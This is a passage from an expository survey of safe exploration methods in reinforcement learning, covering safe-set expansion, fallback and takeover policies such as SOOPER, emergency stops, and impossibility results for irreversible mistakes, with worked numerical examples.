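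Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combined SafeOpt's measurements with the requirement of return. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that the agent knows where each action leads and that the outcome is never random. Only the safety of each state is unknown. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Calculate an upper and a lower bound on safety in every state, and keep the tightest bounds found so far, so that a certified state stays certified.
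2. Apply the certification rule. Of the states that pass, admit those that the agent can reach in one move from the old safe set and from which it can return to that set through states that passed.
3. Find the *expanders*, which are safe states where a good measurement could certify a state that is not yet in the set.
4. Take the shortest safe path to the expander with the widest gap between its bounds, and measure there.

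The agent stops when the gap is small enough at every expander. Turchetta and colleagues proved that if the assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent never enters an unsafe state during the run. This guarantee is stronger than the one in Moldovan and Abbeel's method, which applies to each plan separately. Turchetta and colleagues also proved that after a finite number of measurements, the agent will have found every state that any algorithm could certify as safe from the same start with the same precision.

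To get this guarantee, the lower bound has to be √β standard deviations below the prediction, where

β = 2B + 300 γ log³(t/δ)

B limits how irregular the safety function can be, γ is how much t measurements could reveal about it, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. If γ is 1 and δ is 0.05, the first measurement requires a margin of about 90 standard deviations, so the agent would hardly ever move.

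In their experiment, Turchetta and colleagues therefore fixed β at 2, a margin of about 1.4 standard deviations. A move that barely passes then has about an 8% chance of being unsafe, even if the Gaussian process is a perfect model. They also took the lower bound for each new state directly from the Gaussian process and used the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders. The experiment shows that a relaxed version of SafeMDP can work, but the theorem does not cover that version.

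The experiment used a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars with a hill that the rover couldn't climb and a crater that it couldn't leave. The rover would fail on slopes steeper than 30 degrees, so the threshold was set at 25 degrees. The rover explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds, without an unsafe move.

Turchetta and colleagues then removed parts of the algorithm to see what each contributed. Without the return condition, the rover soon got stuck with no safe way to its next target. With the return condition but no safety threshold, it drove into the crater and eventually attempted a climb that was too steep. A rover that moved at random also attempted an unsafe climb. When the rover measured the most uncertain safe places instead of looking for expanders, it stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

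### Making the calculation cheaper

The computation a Gaussian process needs grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements take about a thousand times as much computation. This is a problem for a rover with a small computer.

Murali and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with a local average in an algorithm called CoLSAFE-MDP. It estimates the safety of a square of the map by averaging the measurements taken within a distance λ (the *bandwidth*) of that square. A new measurement changes the averages only in nearby squares, so each update takes the same time however much data the agent already has. The algorithm keeps SafeMDP's certification rule and its conditions on reaching and returning, then looks for reward inside the certified area.

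If all nearby measurements count equally, the error of an average of N measurements is at most

Lλ + (σ/N) √(1 + N) √(2 ln((2|S|/δ) √(1 + N)))

with probability at least 1 − δ for all squares and times together. Here σ is the size of the measurement noise and |S| is the number of squares. The first term arises because the average includes neighbouring squares, where safety may be different. In Murali and colleagues' test on a 20-by-20 grid, L was 0.08, λ was 1, σ was 0.04 and δ was 0.05. The error bound is then 0.33 after one measurement and 0.10 after a hundred, and it can never fall below 0.08.

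This makes the agent more cautious. To certify a square one step away, it must subtract at least 0.08 for error and another 0.08 for distance, so an agent whose estimates are only 0.15 above the threshold cannot expand at all, however often it measures. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs more rounds of exploration than the Gaussian-process method they compare it with, but each round is so much faster that their algorithm still expands its safe set sooner in real time.

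In a simulation on Martian terrain, with a 40-by-40 grid and a slope limit of 29 degrees, CoLSAFE-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds with no violations. SNO-MDP, a Gaussian-process method that Wachi and Sui published in 2020, took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. The CoLSAFE-MDP paper also reports that its method certified nearly three times as many safe states, 1,979 against 674. But the map has only 1,600 squares, about a sixth of them unsafe, so the larger figure cannot be a count of different safe squares.

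The speed advantage doesn't depend on that figure. The safety guarantee depends on L, which Murali and colleagues left at 0.08 for the Martian terrain. They measured slope by its tangent, which is 0 on flat ground and about 0.55 at 29 degrees. A constant of 0.08 therefore assumes that flat ground can't become dangerously steep within six squares, which is false for many crater rims.

### When the agent does not know how it will move

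All the methods described since SafeOpt assume that the agent knows where its actions lead, but a helicopter that is learning to fly lacks that knowledge.

In a 2017 paper on safe learning with stability guarantees, Berkenkamp, Turchetta, Schoellig and Krause addressed the case where an agent doesn't fully know how its actions change its state. They used a *Lyapunov function* V, which is zero at a target state, such as a steady hover, and positive everywhere else. The energy of a swinging pendulum with friction is one example. If the policy lowers V from every state in the region where V is at most c, the agent never leaves that region and keeps moving towards the target, so the region is a safe set from which the agent can return to the target.

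The agent models its own movement with a Gaussian process and certifies a state only if V would fall even in the worst case the model allows. Suppose V is 4 in some state and the model predicts that it will be 3.2 a step later, give or take 1. In the worst case V rises to 4.2, so the agent cannot certify the state. If more data narrow the margin to 0.5, the worst case is 3.7 and the agent can certify the state. The agent collects these data inside the region it has already certified, and the region grows as the model improves. Someone has to find a suitable V first, which can be difficult when the machine is complicated.

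*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) examines how far this kind of expansion can go. In its method, *safe equilibrium exploration* (SEE), the agent lists every next state that each action might lead to. A *feasible zone* is a set of state-action pairs that the agent can stay within forever, whichever of the listed outcomes occurs. This is stricter than requiring only the current state to be safe. For example, a cart at position 19 moving 3 units per step is within a limit of 20, but it will be at 22 a step later whatever it does.

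SEE alternates between finding the largest feasible zone under the current lists of possible outcomes and shortening those lists. The agent tries every action in the zone, which leaves one possible outcome for each state-action pair there. For pairs outside the zone, SEE uses these results to remove outcomes that would break the Lipschitz limit. If an action took the cart to position 10 and the constant is 1.73, a state-action pair one unit from the one tried cannot lead to a state more than 1.73 units from position 10. Shorter lists allow a larger zone, which provides more data. The process ends at an *equilibrium*, when neither the zone nor the lists change.

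Yang and colleagues proved that the zone never shrinks from one round to the next, and that it can grow only if data from inside it rule out some outcomes outside it. Ruling out those outcomes requires a continuity assumption, such as a Lipschitz constant. Finding the shortest possible lists is NP-hard, so their practical version removes only the outcomes it can rule out quickly.

SEE was tested in three simulations and had no violations in any of them. For a cart on a line, it took 8 rounds to find 100% of the largest safe zone possible with perfect knowledge. It found 96% for a vehicle steering around an obstacle, but only 52% for a pendulum. The results don't establish whether the rest of the pendulum's zone was impossible to certify or whether the shortcut used in SEE missed it.

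The cart's results depended heavily on the constant:

| Assumed Lipschitz constant | Share of the largest zone found |
|---|---|
| 1.73 (the true value) | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.1% |
| 2.50 | 0.8% |

An overestimate of 10% did not change the final zone, but one of 16% stopped the exploration almost immediately. The sudden change probably occurs because positions and speeds on the grid are whole numbers. A constant of 2 allows the outcomes of neighbouring actions to differ by two whole units, which is as wide as the agent's initial uncertainty, so measurements rule out very little.

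Yang and colleagues recommend starting with an overestimate of the constant and lowering it until the zone is a reasonable size, without going below the true value. But designers usually don't know the true value, and the zone keeps growing even when the constant is too low. Yang and colleagues suggest estimating the constant from the steepest changes in recorded data. This would help, but the recordings only cover places the machine has already been, and a helicopter's behaviour may change much more abruptly near its limits than in a gentle hover.

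SEE also slows down quickly as problems grow, since its running time can increase with the cube of the number of state-action pairs. Each state in the three simulations took only two or three numbers to describe. SEE would be too slow for states as detailed as those of García and Fernández's helicopter.

### When movement is partly random

A rover on sand may skid and miss its target even if its model is perfect. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) extend the method of expanding a safe region to this case. They assume that the agent knows the probability of each outcome of a move but not which states are safe.

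Random movement changes both parts of the second condition. Before the agent moves to a new state, every state where it might end up must be safe and allow a return. If a rover heading north can skid to the north-east or north-west, all three squares must meet both requirements. A single planned path home is not enough, because a skid can take the rover off it. In every state, the agent needs an action that has some chance of bringing it closer to home and no chance of taking it out of the safe set. It may need many attempts, but with a finite number of states it eventually gets home with probability 1. If each attempt has a 35% chance of making progress, the chance of 20 failures in a row is about 0.02%.

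Shinde and colleagues compared their method with GoOSE, an algorithm that Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause published in 2019. GoOSE expands the safe set only in directions that help it reach a chosen goal, and it assumes that moves are not random. For a fairer comparison, Shinde and colleagues let it replan whenever the next state in its plan looked unsafe.

| Simulated test | Method | Reached the goal | Violated the safety limit |
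|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a grid, 80 runs | GoOSE | 35% | 65% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Robot in continuous space, 425 runs | GoOSE | 42% | 50% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70% | 7% |
| | The same with a shrinking margin | 88% | 10% |

In the grid test, the robot moved in the intended direction only 35% of the time and otherwise slipped diagonally to either side. It had no violations in 80 runs, which is impressive but still compatible with a true violation rate of almost 4%.

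The continuous version gives up the guarantee of return because tracking exact sets of states would take too much computation. Shinde and colleagues attribute its violations mainly to poorly chosen settings for the Gaussian process. The version in the last row reduces its safety margin by 1% each time it runs out of places to explore, down to 1.45 standard deviations. This lets it reach the goal more often but also causes more violations.

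They also applied the method to a robot arm that had to push its way past containers that looked identical but differed in weight and balance. Tipping any container by more than 18 degrees counted as unsafe. In 55 simulated runs, a version of GoOSE adapted to this task violated the limit 51% of the time. The new method violated it in 4% of runs and reached the goal in 82%. When the method assumed slightly more randomness, it never violated the limit but reached the goal in 76% of runs.

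Finally, a real robot arm pushed past Pringles cans that the researchers had filled with different amounts of rock and packing foam. It reached the goal in both an easy and a hard arrangement without tipping a can too far. The comparison method knocked cans over, but it went straight for the goal and ignored safety, so the test is weak evidence of how the tested method compares with others that account for safety.

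### Where expansion stops

All these methods need a safe starting point, or *safe seed*. Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration "hopeless" without one. Formally, SafeMDP can start from a single safe state with an action that leads back to it. In practice, the seed also has to be large enough for the first measurements to provide information about the states around it. SEE started with exact knowledge of how its cart would move in a small region around the cart's resting point. When that region had a radius of 2 units, SEE eventually found the whole zone, but with a radius of 1 it found only 0.4%. A teacher's demonstrations could provide a larger seed if the teacher was safe and conditions have not changed since.

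An agent also cannot cross an unsafe gap. Suppose a narrow ravine separates two flat areas, and no safe route leads around it. Any state on the far side is farther away than the ravine, so a correct Lipschitz bound that excludes the ravine also excludes everything directly behind it. Even if a satellite photograph showed that the far side was safe, the agent could not get there safely. Yang and colleagues note that to explore a separate safe region, someone would have to start the agent again inside it. Similarly, an agent that expands its set of safe policies step by step will never find the best way of driving if it is very different from the current one and everything in between is dangerous.

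Abrupt hazards give no gradual warning. A thin patch of ice may hold a robot's weight until it breaks, and measurements on the solid ice beside it would give no sign of danger. Turchetta and colleagues point out that safety is impossible to guarantee without prior knowledge if it can change abruptly between neighbouring states.

Designers can sometimes make the safety measure for an abrupt hazard change gradually. A container's tipping angle stays at zero until the robot arm touches the container, so Shinde and colleagues added a term to the safety measure that rises to 5 as the arm approaches, and set the limit at 23 to allow for it. The arm could then detect increasing danger before contact. This was possible only because they knew which objects might tip and where those objects were.

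The rule also certifies only what the agent measures. In SafeMDP's Mars test, the safety measure was the height of the current square minus the height of the next one, with a limit on how far the rover could climb. Every descent passed, however steep, so the rover could certify a drop of several metres as long as some other route led back up. Such a fall would probably wreck a real rover. Moldovan and Abbeel had limited descents to 45 degrees in their Mars test. Similarly, Shinde and colleagues' arm measured tipping caused by its own contact with a container, but not the effects of containers pushing against each other.

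More measurements would catch these particular harms. Designers can set a threshold for each measurement and add a state to the safe region only if it meets every threshold. But they have to anticipate each harm, and they need a sensor that detects it before it becomes serious.

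## Falling back on a cautious policy

An agent that expands a safe region has to certify each new state before entering it, which takes too much computation when many numbers describe a state. An agent with a *fallback policy* checks only whether the fallback could still keep the total harm within the safety budget after the next action. If it could, the learning policy acts; otherwise, the fallback takes over. The fallback has to be safe but can be mediocre at the task. It can be an old controller, a policy trained in a simulator or one learned from stored data.

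### A turbine that is already lost

In 2008, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues proposed falling back on a cautious policy in industrial plants in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. They call a step *fatal* if its reward falls below a set threshold. A state is *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee that the agent will avoid a fatal step from there. It is *critical* if a safe policy exists but a wrong action could be fatal or lead to a supercritical state. The agent may pass through critical states but must never enter a supercritical one.

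They tested the scheme on a simulated gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but it can also make the combustion chamber hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. At each step, the agent can raise or lower the fuel f by 0.05 or leave it alone. The humming h then becomes

h′ = max(2f′h, f′/5)

where f′ is the new fuel level. Strong humming therefore grows when the fuel is above 0.5 and fades when it is below. The reward is 4f′² − ((h′ − f′/5)/5)², and a step is fatal if the reward is less than −1. Suppose the fuel is at 0.9 and the humming at 3, and the agent cuts the fuel as fast as it can:

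| Step | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 2.92 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 5.10 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 8.16 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12.24 | −3.60 |

Every other sequence of actions also leads to a fatal step, so the turbine's failure is already unavoidable at step 0. But its reward at that step is more than twice the best policy's average of 1.166 per step, so a check based on the current reward would not detect the problem.

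Hans and colleagues use a *safety function*, which predicts the lowest reward the agent will receive if it takes a given action and follows the fallback policy from then on. The agent learns this function from what happens when the fallback policy takes over during exploration. It also tries every action that seems safe near its starting point before it moves farther away.

If a plant has no safe controller, the agent can learn a fallback from recorded data. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the sum of rewards, which can hide one disastrous step among many good ones. Hans and colleagues maximise the worst reward still to come:

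Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min[r(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

They tried two fallbacks. One was a simple controller that raised the fuel when it was at 0.4 or less and lowered it otherwise, and the other was trained on 324 recorded steps taken by a teacher. With both fallbacks, the agent explored without a fatal step. The learned one was worse at keeping the turbine safe, so the safety function ruled out actions earlier and the agent explored a smaller area. Even so, the data from either experiment were enough to learn a policy as good as the best possible one.

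The turbine's state consists of only two numbers, so the safety function was fairly easy to learn. Hans and colleagues left open how to estimate the function's errors, which matter more in larger problems.

### Recovery, reset and guide policies

Later methods use neural networks for both the check and the fallback. *Leave No Trace* (Eysenbach and colleagues, 2018) trains a reset policy alongside the task policy. The reset policy returns the agent to its starting state and keeps it out of states that are nearly impossible to leave (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, *Mo′ States Mo′ Problems*, 2019). If the reset policy fails to reach any state on the designers' list of safe states, the agent needs an outside reset. In Recovery RL (2021), a network called a *safety critic* estimates the risk of each proposed action, and a recovery policy takes over when the risk is too high.

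A recovery policy only returns the agent to safety. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), Yang, Simão and colleagues train a *guide* that also explores. The guide trains in a simulator or laboratory, where it incurs costs for unsafe behaviour but has no task. Its reward is the distance it moves at each step, so it learns to travel widely while keeping its costs within a limit.

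A second policy, the *student*, then learns the real task. The student acts first in each episode, and if it incurs any cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends. The student also earns a bonus for actions that the guide would be likely to choose. This bonus shrinks as the student becomes safer.

In three simulated navigation tasks, this arrangement stayed within the cost limit throughout training. The only other method that did so relied on an expert already trained on the real task. When the student acted without the guide, it exceeded the limit early in training. When only the guide acted, the agent was safe, but the student did not learn a good safe policy from watching it. Yang and colleagues also tried reducing the guide's share of control on a fixed schedule, regardless of the student's costs, but this was unsafe in the two harder tasks.

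The guide takes over only after something has gone wrong. This is acceptable if the safety budget allows a few minor accidents, such as bumping into a vase, but a helicopter may crash after its first unsafe action. The method also assumes that the guide's actions cause the same amount of harm in the real task as they did in training, and few simulators are accurate enough to guarantee this.

### How SOOPER decides who acts

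SOOPER, which Wendl and colleagues published in January 2026, checks each action before the agent takes it and allows for errors in its predictions. It has a fallback policy and a learned model of how actions change the agent's state. The model gives a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ for every state and action. A description of the agent's world is *plausible* if it differs from μ by at most βσ in every state and action, where β is the safety factor from the calibration condition. SOOPER updates μ and σ after each episode and keeps only the descriptions that have been plausible every time, so the set of descriptions never grows.

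Ideally, the check would use the plausible description in which the fallback does the most harm, but finding it would take too much computation. SOOPER uses its average predictions instead and adds a penalty for uncertainty:

Q(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (c(sₜ, aₜ) + λ‖σ(sₜ, aₜ)‖)]

This is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the fallback policy afterwards. The cost of each step is c, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Wendl and colleagues proved that if λ is large enough, the estimate is at least as high as the cost under the worst plausible description.

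At step t, the learning policy may act if

C + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d

where C is the discounted cost so far and d is the budget. Otherwise the fallback takes over and, in the version that the proof covers, keeps control until the episode ends.

Suppose the budget is 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and the cost so far is 6 at step t = 1. The learner proposes an action with an estimated future cost of 5. The sum is 6 + 0.9 × 5 = 10.5, which exceeds the budget, so the fallback acts. Part of that 5 is a penalty for uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent collects data, even though the action remains just as dangerous. If the estimate has fallen to 4 when the learner reaches the same position in a later episode, the sum is 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 9.6, and the learner may act.

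The rule works because the fallback can still take over safely after any action that passes the check. If the check fails at step 8, it passed at step 7, so the cost so far plus the fallback's expected cost from the next state was within the budget. The fallback can therefore take over at step 8 without exceeding it. If the check fails at the start, the fallback runs the whole episode, which is safe by assumption. Wendl and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode, including those early in learning.

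TS2C, the method for learning from imperfect teachers, makes a similar calculation but lets extra reward offset extra harm. SOOPER's budget stays the same regardless of the reward.

However, discounting weakens the rule late in an episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, a predicted cost of 100 counts as 90 at step 1 but only about 0.5 at step 50. Wendl and colleagues measured undiscounted costs in their experiments, so discounting didn't lower the costs they reported, but the theorem limits only the discounted cost. A discount factor closer to 1 gives later harm more weight, but the proof then requires a larger penalty for uncertainty.

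### Learning to do better than the fallback

SOOPER trains the learning policy in its model of the world, where mistakes do no damage. A simulated episode ends as soon as the takeover rule would switch to the fallback policy. The learning policy then receives a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of what the fallback would earn from that state.

Suppose the learner earns 8 points before a takeover and the fallback would earn at least 20 more. Without discounting, this route is worth 28 points, so the learner will prefer a route without a takeover only if it earns more than 28. It therefore learns to avoid takeovers only where it can outperform the fallback.

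SAILR (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) also treats a takeover as the end of an episode, but its designers have to choose the final reward themselves. Wendl and colleagues point out that SAILR's performance guarantee depends on takeovers becoming rare, and that Wagener and colleagues give no conditions under which this happens.

SOOPER also adds a bonus proportional to σ to the reward, which draws the learner towards states where the model is uncertain. In the real world, the takeover rule keeps it out of states where the uncertainty is too great. Data from near that limit reduce the model's uncertainty, so the learner can go farther in later episodes. SOOPER thus enlarges the set of policies it can run safely without having to list them.

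*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) separates learning about the environment from pursuing reward. For a fixed number of episodes, the algorithm ignores the task and runs the safe policy it expects to learn the most from, and then it pursues reward. Because ActSafe has no fallback policy, it must certify a whole policy before running it, by checking that the expected cost stays within the budget even under the worst plausible model of the environment.

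ActSafe also has a proof that it stays within its budget in every episode and ends with a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can reach safely. But the number of exploratory episodes in the theorem grows at least with the sixth power of their length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by at least 64. The agent may also perform very badly at the task during these episodes.

In two simple simulations, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without any safety penalties, while a version that ignored uncertainty was unsafe. For tasks with camera images, it needed a warm-up of 200,000 steps during which safety did not count, because an untrained network cannot predict which actions are safe. After the warm-up, it broke the safety limit much less than competing methods. SOOPER avoids a dangerous warm-up on the real machine by starting with a fallback policy that is already safe.

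SOOPER's second theorem concerns performance during learning. The regret is the total shortfall in return compared with the best safe policy, and over N episodes it is at most of the order of

Γ^(7/2) √N

where Γ measures how much the data could reveal about the agent's world. If Γ stayed constant, a hundred times as many episodes would reduce the average shortfall per episode to a tenth. In fact Γ grows with the amount of data, and the bound implies that the average shortfall disappears only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N.

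### Tests in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car. They trained each fallback policy under slightly wrong physics, such as pole lengths or motor strengths that differed from those in the test. They compared SOOPER with SAILR and with two standard methods for constrained learning that give no guarantee during training. All the methods started from the same fallback policy. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training in all five tasks, and in each task it performed at least as well as every other method that stayed within the budget.

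In another test, the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart while keeping it away from forbidden positions, using only three small greyscale images at a time. SOOPER performed nearly optimally and met the safety limit. It also met the limit in a navigation task where the fallback policy was learned from 2 million stored transitions without a simulator, and it earned more reward than the other methods.

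The hardest test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while the controller chose an action 60 times a second. The fallback came from a simulator that used basic equations of motion. Across five random seeds, the car earned roughly twice as much reward by the end of training as its starting policy did, and it met the constraint throughout learning. SOOPER also improved safely from a fallback trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving.

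This is strong evidence for a method that learns on real hardware, but the car may still have touched a tyre. The constraint weighted each collision in proportion to the car's kinetic energy, so a policy could meet it despite a few gentle bumps. Five runs are also too few to rule out fairly frequent failures. Even if 45% of runs broke the constraint on average, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in five.

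In one experiment, Wendl and colleagues let simulated episodes continue after the fallback took over. The learner then had no signal that it was triggering the fallback, and it failed to reach the best safe performance. In another, they added random noise of up to 0.25 to every action, on a scale from −1 to 1. SOOPER still met its limits on all five tasks, although the fallbacks had trained without this noise.

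### What the guarantee depends on

The fallback must limit the harm from any state where it takes over. SOOPER's safety proof requires a fallback that is safe from the normal starting states. The takeover rule then has to keep the learner in states where the fallback can still limit the harm. A mediocre fallback therefore tends to reduce performance before it reduces safety, as it did with the turbine. If the fallback would cause more harm than the best safe policy from some states, SOOPER may never reach that policy. It then converges to the best policy the fallback can support.

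The rule uses the learned model to predict how well the fallback would perform, so the model's uncertainty must be calibrated. Wendl and colleagues measure uncertainty by how much the models in an ensemble disagree. This worked well in their tests but can fail when familiar states have new consequences. On the wet floor, for example, the car's ensemble would predict with almost no uncertainty that the fallback can brake in time, with a harm of perhaps 1. If there has been no harm so far, the sum is about 1, which is under the budget of 10, so the rule lets the learner drive on towards the wall.

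The theorems also assume that designers know how sharply the dynamics, costs and rewards can change between nearby states and actions, and how irregular the dynamics can be. The bound on irregularity helps to determine β, and β affects the penalty:

λ = K × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √D) β/τ

Here D is the number of values that describe a state, τ is the size of the random noise in the agent's movement, and K depends mainly on the largest possible cost of a step. If γ = 0.99, D = 4, β = 2, τ = 0.1 and K = 1, then λ = 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.01 in a single step adds about 59 to the predicted cost, so an agent with a budget of 10 would almost never let the learner act.

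Designers therefore have to choose a smaller λ in practice. Wendl and colleagues tried several values on the cart and pole. Larger values kept the cost within the limit more reliably, and smaller ones gave better performance. The experiments support the practical version of SOOPER, but the theorem doesn't cover a λ chosen this way.

Finally, episodes must reset. In the proof, the fallback keeps control until the episode ends, so an agent that never reset would stop learning permanently the first time the fallback took over. The budget also resets with each episode, so a small crash risk that fits within it can add up over many episodes, as it did over the delivery robot's trips. Resetting is impossible after a crash that destroys the machine. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem, along with limits on the probability of entering particular states.

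### Why stopping is not always safe

The simplest fallback is to stop. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) give their agent an emergency stop that returns it to the start from any state. Their method, MASE, calculates an upper bound on the safety cost of every available action. The agent may choose only actions whose upper bound is within its remaining allowance. If there are none, it triggers the stop before exceeding the allowance.

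MASE then penalises the action that led to the dead end by

k / (smallest uncertainty about the cost of any action in the new state)

where k is a constant. If k is 1 and the uncertainty is 0.5, the penalty is 2. If the uncertainty is 0.01, the penalty is 100. An early stop that more data might have made unnecessary therefore does little to discourage the agent, while a well-founded one makes it avoid the same action in future. MASE also revises old penalties as its estimates improve.

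On two simulated navigation tasks, with five random seeds each, MASE stayed within its limit in every episode, including during training. Three of the other four methods broke the limit repeatedly, and the fourth broke it in some episodes. MASE's final policies earned less reward than theirs. Wachi and colleagues attribute this to the stops, which cut exploration short when the uncertainty estimates were too cautious.

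The guarantee depends on a stop that works everywhere. Wendl and colleagues object that this amounts to being able to "stop time" at any state. A simulator can do that, but a helicopter that cuts its engine in mid-air keeps moving, and a car that halts in the fast lane may cause a collision. Even cutting the fuel at every step could not save Hans and colleagues' turbine. Wachi and colleagues accept that stops are too expensive in hazardous places where people would have to retrieve the agent. They suggest that the agent learn to return by itself in such places, as in *Leave No Trace*, but leave this to future work.

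Ainsworth and colleagues use emergency stops mainly to speed up learning. Their agent's episode ends, with no further reward, whenever it leaves the set of states that an expert visits. They proved that the best policy under this rule falls short of the expert by at most

H × Σ h(s)

where H is the number of steps in an episode, h(s) is the probability that the expert visits state s during an episode, and the sum covers the states outside the set. No step earns more than 1 point. If episodes last 100 steps and these probabilities add up to 0.02, the loss is at most 2 points out of a possible 100.

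In a simulated walk across a frozen lake, researchers replaced the half of the states that the expert visited least with stops. Agents learned much faster and ended up almost as good. As few as ten runs by the expert were enough to choose the states well. In another simulation, a two-legged "cheetah" often learned to flip over and scoot along on its back. Adding stops to rule out such states led to faster running.

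These stops have two weaknesses as a safety measure. They act only after the agent has left the expert's states, when the harm may already have happened, and they prevent the agent from learning anything about the states beyond those.

Stopping works for machines that are safe when they stand still. Wendl and colleagues tested SAILR with a fallback that only braked a small simulated robot. The robot stayed within its safety limit, but it learned to reach a smaller goal more slowly than it did with SOOPER, whose fallback could already reach a larger one. A helicopter's fallback has to keep it flying until it can land, so the fallback must take over while there is still enough height to recover.

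## What can be proved when mistakes are irreversible

The methods described so far all start with outside help, such as a teacher, a safe starting region or a fallback policy. A small puzzle shows why an agent needs this help.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent has two actions and has tried neither. One action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other leads to a state that gives 0 forever. The agent can't observe anything that would tell it which action is which.

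Suppose an algorithm chooses the left-hand action with probability p. The agent then ends up in Hell with probability p if Hell is on the left, and 1 − p if it is on the right. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, so every algorithm has some environment in which it loses at least half of the available reward on average. More computing power would not help, because the agent gets no evidence about where Hell is until it has made a choice it cannot undo.

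Theorists usually ask whether a learner's regret is *sublinear*, meaning that the total shortfall over T steps grows more slowly than T, so the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. In the Heaven or Hell problem, this average stays at a half or more in the worse environment. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a nearly identical example to show that sublinear regret can be impossible even if the agent knows it is in one of only two environments.

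Adding a safe third action that gives a reward of 0.5 forever doesn't solve the problem. An agent that always takes it never goes to Hell, but at every step it gets 0.5 less reward than it would in Heaven.

Most theory assumes regular resets or an ergodic environment, so that no mistake is permanent. Other methods rely on outside knowledge, such as SOOPER's safe fallback policy, or let the agent ask for help.

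Theorists can also define success in a way that hides the problem, by comparing the agent only with the best it could do from its current position. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell then gets a perfect score, because every action there is equally bad. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed to do well by this kind of measure in a broad enough class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

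### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, showed that even this forgiving standard is dangerous. They call an agent *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, the following holds with probability 1 as time goes on:

V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

Here h is everything that has happened so far, V^π(h) is the agent's expected reward from that point on, and V*(h) is the highest expected reward that any policy could achieve from the same point. Both values range from 0 to 1. An agent that has fallen into a trap can meet this standard, since even the best policy would do no better from there.

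Cohen and colleagues proved that such an agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or "incapacitated". An agent is incapacitated if, after some point, it never has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. For an agent in the physical world, that would mean losing most of its ability to do anything.

The proof assumes that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that no course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever. It then goes as follows:

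1. Suppose the agent has tried some plan, such as walking off a particular kind of cliff, exactly n times and never tries it again.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until somebody has carried out the plan n + 1 times, and pays the maximum reward forever afterwards.
3. Everything the agent has seen fits both environments. If it is in the second, one more attempt would take it to heaven, so by never making that attempt it stays far from optimal.
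4. An asymptotically optimal agent must do well in the second environment too. It therefore has to keep trying the plan, and the same argument applies to every other plan that a computer could carry out.

One of these plans destroys the agent. Even a small fixed risk per attempt adds up, as it did over the delivery robot's trips, and the chance of survival falls toward zero as the attempts continue.

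One author wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out for the rest of his life. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

The theorem concerns an agent that runs forever, and it does not give a time by which the agent will be destroyed. It also applies only to agents that must initially treat every computable environment as possible. The argument does not apply if the designer can rule out environments where jumping off a cliff leads to great reward, but ruling them out requires outside knowledge.

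An agent can also avoid the outcome in the theorem by giving up on asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can take a known reward of 0.5 at every step or test a second action, which may start paying 1 at some unknown time. The agent initially believes there is a 25% chance that the second action pays 1 from the start and a 50% chance that it never will. With a discount factor of 0.9, testing the action once at the beginning raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tests it at step 100 and gets nothing, the expected value of another test is at most about 0.46, so the agent stops exploring, even though it may miss a large reward.

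They suggest a more modest goal of doing at least as well as a teacher. Their agent, *Mentee*, explores only by letting the teacher act, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that its performance eventually at least matches the teacher's and that it asks for help less and less. In a simulated grid with permanent traps, the teacher knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its teacher and the three asymptotically optimal agents tested. It let the teacher act in about 7% of steps.

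Mentee explores as safely as its teacher, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent as a whole is not guaranteed to be safe. When it pursues reward on its own, it may destroy itself by generalising badly from what it has learned.

### Why asking now and then is not enough

A teacher can solve the Heaven or Hell problem with one answer. But a realistic agent faces a long series of such choices, and its designers want it to need the teacher less over time. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proved that, in general, this aim conflicts with avoiding catastrophe.

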